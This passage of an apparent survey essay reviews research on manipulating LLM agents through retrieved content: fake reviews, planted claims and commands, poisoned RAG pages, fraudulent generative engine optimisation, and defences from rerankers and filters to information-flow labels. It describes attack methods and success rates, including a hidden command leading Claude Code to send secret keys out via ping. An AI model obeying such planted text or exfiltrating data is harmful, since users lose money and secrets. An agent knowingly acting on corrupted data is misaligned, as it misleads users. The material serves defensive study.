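| Embeddings, five pages | 70% | 49.0% | 31% |

BM25 is an older method that scores pages by the words they share with the query. Retrieval varied widely, but once the model had a poisoned page, it picked LocalGems about half to two-thirds of the time in every setting with enough cases to judge. Five pages made up half the collection or more, so an attacker on the open web would usually find it much harder to get a page retrieved than the 70% and 98% figures imply.

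### Claims and commands on an otherwise fixed set of pages

In Zendel and colleagues' main experiment, commands were slightly more effective than hazards when nothing filtered them. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, found a large advantage for claims. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in real cities, and saved the web pages that each model's search returned. They then edited one saved page and gave the model the full set again in the same order. Because the search results were fixed, any lasting change in the ranking had to come from the edit.

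A second model wrote edits to move a chosen business to first place, revising each edit up to 20 times based on the resulting answer. In each trial, it could use only one of 23 techniques, such as adding a ranked list to the visible text or hiding a claim in an image description. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials and in none of the 160 control runs with the original pages. When the researchers repeated each winning edit ten times in fresh sessions, the business came first in 80.5% of the answers (93.6% for Haiku and 58.3% for Sonnet).

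The 50% headline figure needs some care because it combines two sets of trials. One set of 92 trials covered all the techniques, and 43.5% succeeded. The other 32 trials used only eight techniques chosen for their earlier success, and 68.8% succeeded. The search also mattered, since only 12 trials succeeded at the first attempt.

For the comparison between claims and commands, Caville and colleagues measured how far the business climbed:

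gain = (starting rank − best rank) ÷ (length of the list − 1)

They counted a business missing from the list as one place below the bottom, and capped the gain at 1. A business that rose from outside a list of five to third place would score (6 − 3) ÷ 4 = 0.75. They compared claims with commands that occupied the same part of the page and had the same encoding:

| Where the text went | Average gain, claims | Average gain, commands |
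|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 0.958 | 0.208 |
| Link titles and image descriptions | 0.562 | 0.146 |
| Link titles and image descriptions, encoded in Base64 | 0.500 | 0.375 |

Base64 encodes data as letters and digits that people can't easily read. Sonnet sometimes identified the commands as planted instructions and named the page they came from, but it did not reliably detect the claims. That may explain why the two studies disagree about commands. An attacker can use either commands or claims against a more obedient model, but claims are the better option against one that has learned to detect commands. Zendel and colleagues' browser results fit this explanation, although neither team tested it.

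In one successful trial, the attacking model hid general praise for a tour operator in link titles, but Sonnet gave the operator only an honourable mention. Sonnet's answer justified its top choices with review counts and star ratings, so the attacking model invented similar figures for the operator. The operator rose to second place, though Sonnet still attributed the figures to the business, writing that it "markets itself as top-rated". When the attacking model repeated the claim across many links, the operator dropped off the list. After it removed the repetition, the operator came first and Sonnet stated the invented figures as fact.

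These results come from two models by one company and only eight combinations of model and question. Caville and colleagues also let the attacking model lie, so their comparison doesn't show whether honest claims would work as well.

Persuasion and commands may also be less distinct inside the model. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces the effect of persuasive text to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the context to another. Some heads respond to persuasive keywords and alter a signal attached to the answer options, and later heads copy the option that the signal indicates. The same mechanism appeared under indirect prompt injection. The experiments tested open models on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the mechanism also governs longer answers.

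### Influence without a false statement

In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that accurate text can mislead an agent, which means that even a good fact-checker would not stop every attack. They took questions from existing benchmarks, wrote close variants with different answers, and added accurate documents about the variants to the search results. For instance, an agent asked which film officially won Best Picture might find a true statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and give that film as its answer.

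Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 points on average. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for search, had the largest fall, from 69.3% to 52.0%. Gemini 3 Flash improved on one benchmark, from 43.0% to 52.3%, apparently because it used some of the added facts as clues. The losses were moderate, but checking whether each document was true would have prevented none of them. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from arranging true fragments to suggest a rumour.

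Influence doesn't require a deceptive author either. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) used short, ordinary arguments about remote work and varied only which ones a model read. The model read either five that favoured the office or five mirrored ones that favoured working from home, then made six decisions for a company, such as where to hire and how to assess performance. Each decision had an office-centred, a mixed and a remote-centred option, which can be scored 1, 2 and 3.

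Susceptibility is the difference between the average scores under the two selections:

susceptibility = average score after office documents − average score after remote documents

Suppose that, after reading the office documents, a model chooses the office option in 2 of 10 runs and the mixed option in 8, for an average of 1.8. After reading the remote documents, it chooses the mixed option in 5 runs and the remote option in 5, for an average of 2.5. Its susceptibility is 1.8 − 2.5 = −0.7. A score of zero means the selection of documents made no difference on average, and −2 means the model always chose the office option after the office documents and the remote option after the remote documents.

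Usman checked whether this short test could predict what happens when a model reads much more. Each model also read 45 different documents, all on one side, in a simulated social media feed. Usman fixed the method in advance, then applied it to three families of open models that had not been used to design it. On how to organise teams, IBM's Granite 4 scored −0.90 with both five and 45 documents. On where to hire, it scored −0.50 with five and −0.30 with 45, so the short test was off by 0.20.

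Across the 18 combinations of model and decision, the rank correlation between the short and long tests was 0.855, where 1 would mean that both tests put the combinations in the same order. The short test also got the direction right for 12 of the 13 sizeable effects. It was weaker as a warning system, because four of those 13 effects fell below the threshold Usman had set for flagging a risk.

A separate experiment kept topic, length and strength of argument the same, and varied either which documents the model read or only their order. In a model already known to be susceptible, changing the selection shifted decisions, but reordering the same documents had no reliable effect. When seven model families read the documents as a RAG-style dossier instead of a feed, average susceptibility ranged from −0.108 for LFM2.5, whose decisions hardly changed, to −1.017 for OLMo 3.

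Usman also tried telling the models that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one side. The warning reduced susceptibility by an average of only 0.025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.281). OLMo 3's susceptibility fell by 0.175, but three of the seven families got slightly worse or stayed about the same. Even a balanced dossier shifted decisions from what the models chose with no documents, by an average of 0.117 to 0.483 depending on the model.

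Larger commercial systems resisted influence better. Usman tested three tiers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, named Sol, Terra and Luna. None of the 18 effects of reading 45 documents, the largest of which was −0.40, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The five-document results are less encouraging. Luna's decisions differed by 0.65 to 0.75 between the two five-document selections, but by only 0.05 to 0.40 between the two 45-document selections. Many RAG systems give a model about five passages, so the five-document test may be closer to everyday use. The experiment can't show whether the resistance came from the models or from the software around them.

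All of this evidence comes from synthetic documents about one subject, remote work. Most of the open models were small, with around 4 to 20 billion parameters, and no human readers checked that the opposing arguments were equally good. The experiment establishes that document selection alone can steer some models, but not how often that happens with real documents about medicine or politics.

### Shopping and financial agents

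In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how agents respond to the layout, badges and wording that shops use to influence buyers. They built a mock online shop called ACES, which displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices and ratings, and attached badges at random, then asked an agent to buy one product for a typical person.

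If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that rate to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1, and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures come from a statistical model in which each feature multiplies the odds of purchase. For Claude, the badge's coefficient was 1.06, which multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2.9 to 9, or about 24%. A "Sponsored" badge lowered the same 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

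Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row also made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to select it. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change this. Usman's finding that order had no effect therefore doesn't hold for every task. Choosing one of eight similar products may leave more room for arbitrary preferences than choosing a company policy does.

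Allouah and colleagues also had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Only a quarter of the gains were statistically significant, but some were large, including 23.6 points for an iPhone cover with Gemini. These agents are now old, but a later poster on the same project, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports the same general pattern and names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

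*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as financial advisers in 23-turn conversations with ten investors. Each conversation ran once with accurate data and once with corrupted data that made risky shares appear safe and safe ones risky. With corrupted data, the models recommended something too risky for the investor in 65% to 93% of turns. They never openly questioned the data in the 1,563 corrupted turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the reversed risk figures in about 5 of its 230 turns, but used them anyway.

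The test was deliberately extreme, and the models made unsuitable recommendations in 46% to 78% of turns even with accurate data. Wu and colleagues attribute this high baseline partly to the choice of only ten shares. They also note that developers design agents to rely on their data tools, so the lack of scepticism is unsurprising.

A milder version added misleading headlines without changing the numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recommendations then differed from those in the accurate session by 0.176, on a scale where zero means no difference. Wu and colleagues describe this as significant, but when they repeated accurate sessions with commercially hosted models, the recommendations differed by 0.174 to 0.230. The headlines may have had no effect beyond ordinary variation between runs, so AgentDrift is much better evidence about false data than about persuasive wording.

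### When an agent should change its answer

Critics of this view can reply that users want much of this behaviour. People give agents access to documents so that the documents will affect the answers, and Usman writes that updating on evidence is "the purpose of retrieval". A traveller whose agent reads that a diving centre rents out faulty equipment would want the agent to look elsewhere. Zendel and colleagues didn't test genuine warnings, so readers can't tell from their 60.4% figure whether the agents were gullible or suitably cautious.

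The size of a change in a model's answer also doesn't show whether the evidence justified it. Hu and colleagues built small artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, so they could check whether a set of posts established a conclusion. Models responded similarly whether or not the posts did. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a text's influence on belief from its support for a conclusion.

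Probability theory gives one way to measure support. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true should change according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

In an invented case, 1 in 50 diving centres is unsafe, so the odds that a given centre is unsafe are 1 to 49. Half of the unsafe centres have a review reporting a hazard, and so do 5% of the safe ones. Such a review multiplies the odds by 10, which makes the chance that the centre is unsafe about 17%. If competitors post so many fakes that 25% of safe centres have such a review, it multiplies the odds by only 2, and the chance is about 4%. An agent can't work this out from the review alone, because the answer depends on how easily someone could have posted it falsely.

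By this standard, an agent updates properly when it changes its answer as much as the documents justify, given how they were written and selected. Manipulation exploits the difference between this change and the one the agent actually makes. An honest author can cause the same error by accident. In Lazy Grounding, documents that were true but irrelevant caused it.

Some of the results above are plainly errors on this test. A product's position on the page is almost no evidence of its quality when the shop has shuffled the products, and an answer to a different question doesn't support an answer to this one. An "Overall Pick" badge is harder to judge, since in a real shop it might reflect sales or returns. The remote-work decisions are harder still because they depend partly on preferences. Even so, an agent that learns its documents are a biased selection should give less weight to how many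 of them agree, and the models that Usman warned about this bias mostly didn't make that adjustment.

The hazards in Zendel and colleagues' study fall somewhere in between. Even a small risk of injury may be a good reason to avoid a diving centre if another is available, but it isn't a good reason to choose LocalGems, since there was no better evidence of its safety than the word of the same reviewers. The agents should have been suspicious of reviews that condemned established businesses and all recommended the same newcomer. When the researchers told agents to look for independent support before ruling out a business, most of the attacks failed, which suggests that the agents could weigh the reviews more carefully but didn't by default.

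### Commands and unauthorised actions

Another reply is that hidden commands can do more harm than persuasive evidence. Persuasive reviews mostly affect choices that the user has already asked the agent to make. To steal a password or leak private emails, an attacker usually has to make the agent do something outside its task, and a command is the most direct way to do that. OpenAI reports that the attacks it sees against ChatGPT most often try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to someone else. Fortune (2025) describes how hidden commands in a web page could lead a browser agent to share a user's emails or empty a bank account.

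Commands are also already common on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which Zendel and colleagues cite, reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found planted commands on about 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% were in parts of the page that only software reads. Nobody has a comparable count of persuasive reviews aimed at agents, partly because they look like any other reviews, so the relative frequency of the two techniques is unknown.

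Many real attacks combine commands with persuasion. OpenAI reproduces an email from 2025 that asked an assistant to send an employee's details to an outside address. The email looked like routine office correspondence, and its false claim that the assistant already had full authorisation made the command seem legitimate. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

OpenAI's response is to limit what a deceived agent can do. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, software either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This check can stop a theft whether the attacker used a command or a lie. It helps much less against persuasion such as a fake review of a tour operator, because the user asked for a recommendation and the agent takes no forbidden action by giving one. Commands are probably still the more urgent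 problem for agents that handle secrets or money, but persuasion is the greater concern for agents that mainly choose between products or summarise evidence.

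## The view that sources should be vetted before the agent reads them

One way to stop a fake review from misleading an agent is to keep the agent from reading it. Source vetting means deciding which sites, authors or documents may reach the model, or how much weight each gets. A text that never enters the context can't steer the model, whether it contains a command, a lie or a misleading truth. Vetting can happen in the document collection, the search engine or the retriever.

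Researchers have done little work on defences at the earliest of these points. Xu and colleagues sorted 135 studies of RAG security, published up to April 2026, by where each attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 studies that mainly describe attacks, 42 plant material before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence studies focus on protecting the collection or tracing bad answers back to it, and 12 focus on retrieval.

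### Who can write a page

The need for vetting depends on how easily a stranger can change what an agent reads. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, divide web pages into three classes by who controls publication. Editorial pages, such as licensed news media and brands' own sites, require an institution's authority to publish. Commercial pages, such as marketplace listings, accept text only from sellers, in a fixed format. User-generated content, such as forum posts and self-published blogs, can come from anyone with an account, without an editor's approval.

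Luo and Chen classified the ten pages, mostly in Chinese, that a web search returned for each of 225 products and services. User-generated pages made up 23% of all results but 52% of the top-ranked ones. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers put unidentified sites in the commercial category. A user-generated page can rank well because its host site has a good reputation, even if nobody at the site has checked the text.

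### Why many questions lead to the same pages

Deep-research agents split a user's question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. An attacker can't predict the searches, so their variety might seem to protect the user. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the searches often return the same few pages anyway. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding a good brunch, through three open systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. For each page, they measured recurrence:

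recurrence = questions on a topic that retrieve the page ÷ all questions on that topic

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. The overlap was greatest for topics such as cancelling subscriptions, where people often turn to community discussions and one thread can answer many versions of the question.

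The researchers then added about 13 words promoting something fictitious to the most frequently retrieved user-generated page on each topic. They intercepted the search results to add the text, so the live web stayed unchanged. In one example, a sentence added to a Reddit thread led Co-STORM to call an invented Austin restaurant, Sol Azteca, "highly recommended".

| System | Runs that retrieved the edited page | Reports naming the fake, when retrieved | Reports naming the fake, all runs |
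|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The study's headline range of 38% to 51% covers only the runs in which the agent received the edited page. Across all runs, the fake appeared in 22% to 37% of reports, which is still a large share for a one-sentence edit.

The attack's success varied widely by topic. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* describes a report that presented an invented currency, BananaCoin, as an "emerging" long-term investment. But cryptocurrency was one of the harder topics to attack, and fakes appeared in at most 30% of reports even when the agent retrieved the edited page. The attack rarely reached the agent on the two supplement topics because they had almost no recurring user-generated pages.

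The main test favoured the attacker by putting the planted words in the short excerpt that a search engine shows, where a real comment might not appear. When the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, 18% to 31% of all reports named the fake. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rates may not apply to current products.

Moderators of forums about medical supplements have since reported real attempts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues responded by testing 460 questions adapted from such forums. Co-STORM recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

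### Generative engine optimisation

Many businesses want to influence these reports. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or changing web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or repeat it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as adding statistics or a clear summary to an honest page, but it can also involve fake reviews.

Adding a block of frequently asked questions to a page is common GEO advice, but it probably doesn't increase citations. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Pages with these blocks had 18% more citations than pages without them. The advantage disappeared in comparisons of pages on the same website, because popular sites use the blocks more often. Pages with a paragraph that closely matched users' questions got more citations, even within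 a site.

In one study of ChatGPT citations, measured page features explained 2.8% of the variation among pages on the same site, while ChatGPT's own search results explained 32%. Every page ChatGPT cited came from those results. This supports vetting sources at retrieval, though the study was observational and used small models such as GPT-5.4 nano.

Vetting whole sites may be more practical than vetting single pages. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of ChatGPT the same 80 questions, 20 times each. Between 41% and 45% of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in only one run, but the same sites came back more consistently. Both versions cited only about six pages per answer, out of roughly 20 main candidates. Citations also don't fully show which pages influenced an answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026)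 notes that an answer may cite one page in passing while another supplies the definitions and figures that shape several paragraphs.

At the fraudulent end of GEO, some operators promote products that don't exist. In March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed businesses that had used fake reviews to get an invented brand into the top recommendations of major Chinese AI assistants within hours. Luo and Chen built their experiment around this case. They saved ten search results for each of their 225 products, replaced the most prominent real brand in some pages with a fake one, and asked 12 models for recommendations. They called their measure the fooled rate:

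fooled rate = answers naming the fake brand ÷ (models × products)

With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the fake brand in 42.7% of answers on average, ranging from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most vulnerable model. Of the answers that recommended it, 57% listed it first. With the original pages, none of 275 answers named it.

An operator who relies on public posts would rarely control all three top pages, since only about one of them was user-generated on average, so the test with one altered page is closer to ordinary conditions. When that page ranked first, it fooled six open-weight models 2% to 27% of the time. When it ranked second to tenth, it fooled them only 1% to 4% of the time. Luo and Chen ran this test only on digital products, the three categories with the lowest fooled rates in the main experiment. A single page might fool models more often in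 a field such as dining, where the average rate in the main experiment was 81.7%, compared with 22.8% for phones and computers. Models were fooled less often in categories where their recommendations of real brands already matched.

### Lists and credibility weights

The strictest form of vetting is an allowlist, which lets an agent read only named sources. A hospital might limit its agent to national treatment guidelines and its own protocols. If the hospital also stores approved copies in a curated collection, a stranger can't change the text by editing a web page. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks that assume anyone can add documents are often unrealistic against such collections. An insider could still add a false file, and the copies become outdated unless someone maintains them.

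A blocklist admits every site except those it names. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-generated platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM. This stopped attacks through those sites, and the average rating another language model gave the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But the agent did not search for replacements, so it read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports contained 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

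The researchers conclude that blocking harms the reports, but their scores show hardly any harm. They argue that the ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible, since a fluent restaurant guide can score well without any diner's opinion, but the study didn't measure whether users would find the reports less useful.

Credibility weights are milder than exclusion because they only lower a source's influence. A simple version multiplies a passage's relevance by a credibility score for its source. For example, a hypothetical forum post with relevance 0.9 and credibility 0.5 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a medical guideline with relevance 0.7 and credibility 0.9, which scores 0.63. Someone still has to set the credibility scores, and a single score for a site like Reddit would apply to both its experts and its spammers.

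Luo and Chen tried a cruder version on six open-weight models. They put editorial pages first, commercial pages next and user-generated pages last, without removing any. The fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1%. The experiment may understate how well this ordering could work against real operators. Luo and Chen apparently altered the top three pages regardless of class, so some fake brands were on editorial pages, which the new order moved up.

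### Rerankers

Many RAG systems already include a reranker, which could vet documents before the agent reads them. A reranker is a second model that processes the question together with each of the retriever's best candidates, perhaps 100 of them, and selects the few to pass to the main model. It can detect a passage that repeats the question but then becomes incoherent, which a comparison of embeddings may miss.

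Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that rerankers block many known attacks without any training on malicious examples. They also attached the question to every candidate, which cancelled the advantage of planted texts that already contained it. On Natural Questions, with a small Llama 3 model, the success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 73% to 35%, and that of one version of CorruptRAG fell from 86% to 3%. The reranker also slightly improved accuracy when there was no attack.

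The researchers then wrote planted passages with the reranker in mind. These succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker had no access to the reranker and 72% when the attacker could consult it. With access, a single planted passage per question succeeded 59% of the time. A reranker selects passages that look relevant and well written, and a careful attacker can write such passages. A reranker is still worth having because it stops low-effort attacks and many systems already use one, but its results against older attacks overstate the protection it provides.

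### Filtering planted passages

Other defences inspect each retrieved passage and discard suspicious ones. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) observed that planted passages contain an unusually high proportion of words from the question and the attacker's answer, and they built a filter, FilterRAG, based on this pattern.

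A small language model first reads the question with one passage and writes the answer that the passage suggests. The software then counts how often words from the question and that answer, or words with similar meanings, occur in the passage. It divides the count by the number of different words in the passage:

frequency density = occurrences of question and answer words ÷ different words in the passage

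Suppose a planted passage has 30 different words, and words from the question and answer appear in it 12 times. Its density is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4. A genuine encyclopaedia passage with 80 different words and 8 such occurrences has a density of 0.1. FilterRAG's default threshold is 0.2, so it discards the planted passage and keeps the genuine one. After checking every candidate, it gives the best of the remaining passages to the main model.

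With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the filter cut the attack success rate from 88% to 3%. Accuracy recovered from 11% to 76%, compared with 83% in a system with no planted texts. The threshold matters a great deal, as results with GPT-4 on MS MARCO, another question-answering dataset, show:

| Threshold | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
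| 0.5 | 54% | 28% |

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more planted passages but also removes more good ones. The best setting could differ between collections, and an operator would need labelled examples of poisoned text to find it. Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG, in a small setting where two of every four retrieved passages were planted. A legitimate help page that repeats a customer's question and answers it briefly would presumably also have a high density, and Chen and Koudas found that AI search tools tend to favour pages that match users' questions.

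*TrustRAG* (2025) instead sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and looks for a suspiciously tight group. An attacker who plants several passages for one question often produces them in the same way, so their embeddings lie close together. The method has less evidence to use when the attacker plants only one passage. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, TrustRAG reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 72% to 48%, but increased the time needed for 100 questions from about 3 minutes to 17.

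TRIS re-embeds the retrieved passages with a different model and keeps the largest cluster, discards passages that open by repeating the question, and can use a language model to check whether a passage contradicts that model's existing knowledge. Bin Munir and colleagues found that it performed about as well as a basic version of TrustRAG on two datasets and much better on MS MARCO, where 4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 20% for TrustRAG. It also lost some good evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, accuracy remained 16 points below that of a system under no attack.

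When attackers paraphrased the question instead of repeating it, the second check caught almost nothing, and 32% of attacks succeeded on Natural Questions. Running the language-model check on every passage cut the success rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The instructions for that check allow for legitimate updates, but it could still reject true news that contradicts the model's training if the model doesn't recognise the news as an update.

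Filters that look for strange text can miss well-written falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, on 300 ordinary user-generated snippets and 300 with planted sentences. The snippets with planted sentences had lower perplexity because a language model had written the additions. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore have discarded more ordinary snippets than altered ones.

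Checking the finished report didn't help either, because naming a fake changed only a sentence or two. Reports that named a fake were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. The researchers also considered having a language model judge every user-generated snippet. They estimated that this would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, but they didn't measure how many planted snippets it would catch.

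### Leaving the judgement to the model

Developers might not need lists or filters if models could recognise reliable sources themselves. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on conflicting claims from different types of source and found that the models generally favoured governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, which is roughly the order a cautious human might choose.

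*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models with pairs of texts that had the same meaning but different source labels. The models' preferences were often sensible. When choosing papers for a seminar, they selected those labelled as from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time if the subject was health, but only 19% if it was computer vision.

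Source labels could also outweigh the content. In one experiment, models chose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 news events. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling models not to be biased towards any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

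A model that relies on source names is vulnerable to impersonation. Khan and colleagues found that models treated a source's different names and web addresses alike when they looked similar, which an attacker could exploit with a lookalike address. The models also failed to recognise some genuine identities. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle. The twelve models tested were mostly small and are now old, and larger models had stronger preferences, so newer systems may behave differently.

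General warnings may even make models easier to fool. Luo and Chen told 12 models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources supported. This raised the rate at which the models were fooled by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The rate rose by an average of 24 points for the six closed models but fell by about 3 for the open-weight models. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning made models consider a fake brand they would otherwise have ignored. In a separate test of two models, turning on reasoning raised the rate by 18 and 9 points.

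### Objections to vetting

Allowlists and filters can favour companies that are already well known. Luo and Chen tested a filter that accepted a brand only if the model could have named it without reading anything. It removed 95% of the fakes but also 62% to 79% of the legitimate recommendations, depending on the model. A new company could not pass such a filter, however good its product. Chen and Koudas found that models had little built-in information about the small software vendors in one of their two markets, and that those vendors held a stable place in answers only when search found evidence about them.

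Supporters of vetting can reply that models favour incumbents even without it. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page, which suggests that they came from the model's training data. An operator can inspect a list of approved sources and add a small but reliable site, but correcting a preference inside a model is much harder. This argument is stronger for lists that someone reviews than for automatic filters based on the model's existing knowledge.

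A good reputation also doesn't guarantee that every page on a site is reliable. Newspaper sites can carry readers' comments, and Wikipedia lets the public edit articles. Zhang and colleagues note that one editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, which went undetected for over a decade until 2022. Vetting can be more precise than a list of domains. For instance, a retriever could keep a newspaper's articles and drop the comments beneath them, or prefer a version of a wiki page that has survived several weeks of scrutiny. These measures would stop quick edits, but not false articles that go unnoticed for years, as those on Chinese Wikipedia did.

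The loss of new and local knowledge is harder to avoid. Official sources rarely cover which café has declined since its chef left or how to get past a company's cancellation menu. In Luo and Chen's results, models were most easily misled about dining, local services and supplements, where people tend to rely on other customers' experiences. Vetting could instead depend on the stakes. An agent might use forum posts to suggest a brunch place but ignore them when discussing drug doses. Lowering the rank of user-generated pages preserves more local knowledge than blocking them, though in Luo and Chen's test it prevented only about a sixth of the fake recommendations.

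Whoever maintains the list of approved sources gains influence over what agents report. Khan and colleagues report that Amazon's algorithm for choosing a product's default seller heavily favours offers that Amazon sells or ships itself, while the models they tested gave more weight to price and ratings. A company that vetted sources for a shopping agent could favour its own business in the same way. Even a list compiled in good faith could slant answers on a disputed subject if most of its sources took the same side.

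Search engines already have much of this power, since an agent can't read a page that its search never returns, and they would still have it if operators kept no list of vetted sources. Operators could limit the influence of any one gatekeeper by publishing their criteria, giving excluded sites a way to appeal, and letting users add sources or choose another list. Khan and colleagues similarly recommend letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences. But publishing a list also helps attackers, because it shows them where a planted comment would be most useful.

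## The view that every claim should carry its origin

Filters miss well-written lies, and models are unreliable at judging which sources to believe. Some security researchers therefore want an agent's safety to depend less on anyone's judgement of the text. They think ordinary software around the model should record the provenance of each piece of text, meaning where it came from and what the agent has derived from it. The software would use that record to limit the actions the text can lead to, whatever its wording.

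*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that agent software should treat the language model the way an operating system treats programs. An operating system assumes that any program might be hostile and checks its requests for files or network connections. The researchers note that attackers repeatedly defeated defences built into image-recognition models, and they conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past a language model that has to separate instructions from data by itself.

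The researchers classified eleven real attacks on agents and found a failure to control the flow of information in all of them. In one, a command hidden in a code file led Anthropic's Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through ping, a simple network tool. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping. A rule attached to the keys could have blocked the transfer whichever command was used.

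### How labels spread

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, uses rules of this kind. Software labels data by origin, carries the labels through every step, and blocks actions that depend on data with the wrong label. One label records whether data is trusted, as the user's request normally is, or untrusted, like a web page or the body of an email. A second label records secrecy, so that private data does not reach people who have no right to it.

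When a step combines several pieces of data, the result gets the lowest trust level and the highest secrecy level among them. A summary of a trusted company report and an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted, since the page could have influenced any sentence of the summary.

Influence can also pass through a decision. Suppose a program pays a supplier only if an email describes the bill as overdue. The payment may contain nothing from the email, but the email's author still decides whether it happens. Every action inside such a branch therefore takes on the label of the condition. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, put both ideas into one rule:

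label of a step = label of the current branch ⊔ labels of all the step's inputs

The symbol ⊔ combines labels by taking the higher secrecy and the lower trust. A tool may run only if the combined label has at least the trust level the tool requires and at most the secrecy level the tool is allowed to receive.

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the invoice that a supplier, Acme, has emailed, and the payment tool accepts only trusted inputs:

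| Item | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for the invoice | The user's request | Trusted, so the search runs |
| The email that comes back | A mailbox that strangers can write to | Untrusted |
| The account number and amount, extracted by a model | The email | Untrusted |
| Pay that amount to that account | The request, the account number and the amount | Untrusted, so the software refuses |

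The check blocks the payment when an attacker has changed only the account number, even though the email contains no command and nothing looks odd. It also blocks payment of an honest invoice. The payment would go through if the user had typed the account number and amount. But if the user had also added "only if the email says it's overdue", the software would refuse again, because the decision to pay would depend on untrusted text.

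SPA's planning model writes a complete plan, which the software checks before any tool runs. Girrens and Wang tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano. With the label checks on, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but task completion when no attack was present fell from 53% to 29%, mostly because the checks rejected the plans. Without the checks, only four attacks succeeded, since a plan written before the agent reads anything is already hard to hijack.

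This trade-off looks poor, but the benchmark probably understates what the labels add. Its attacks are commands that try to add new actions, whereas a forged account number needs no command. An agent following a fixed plan without labels would send money to the forged account.

### CaMeL and FIDES

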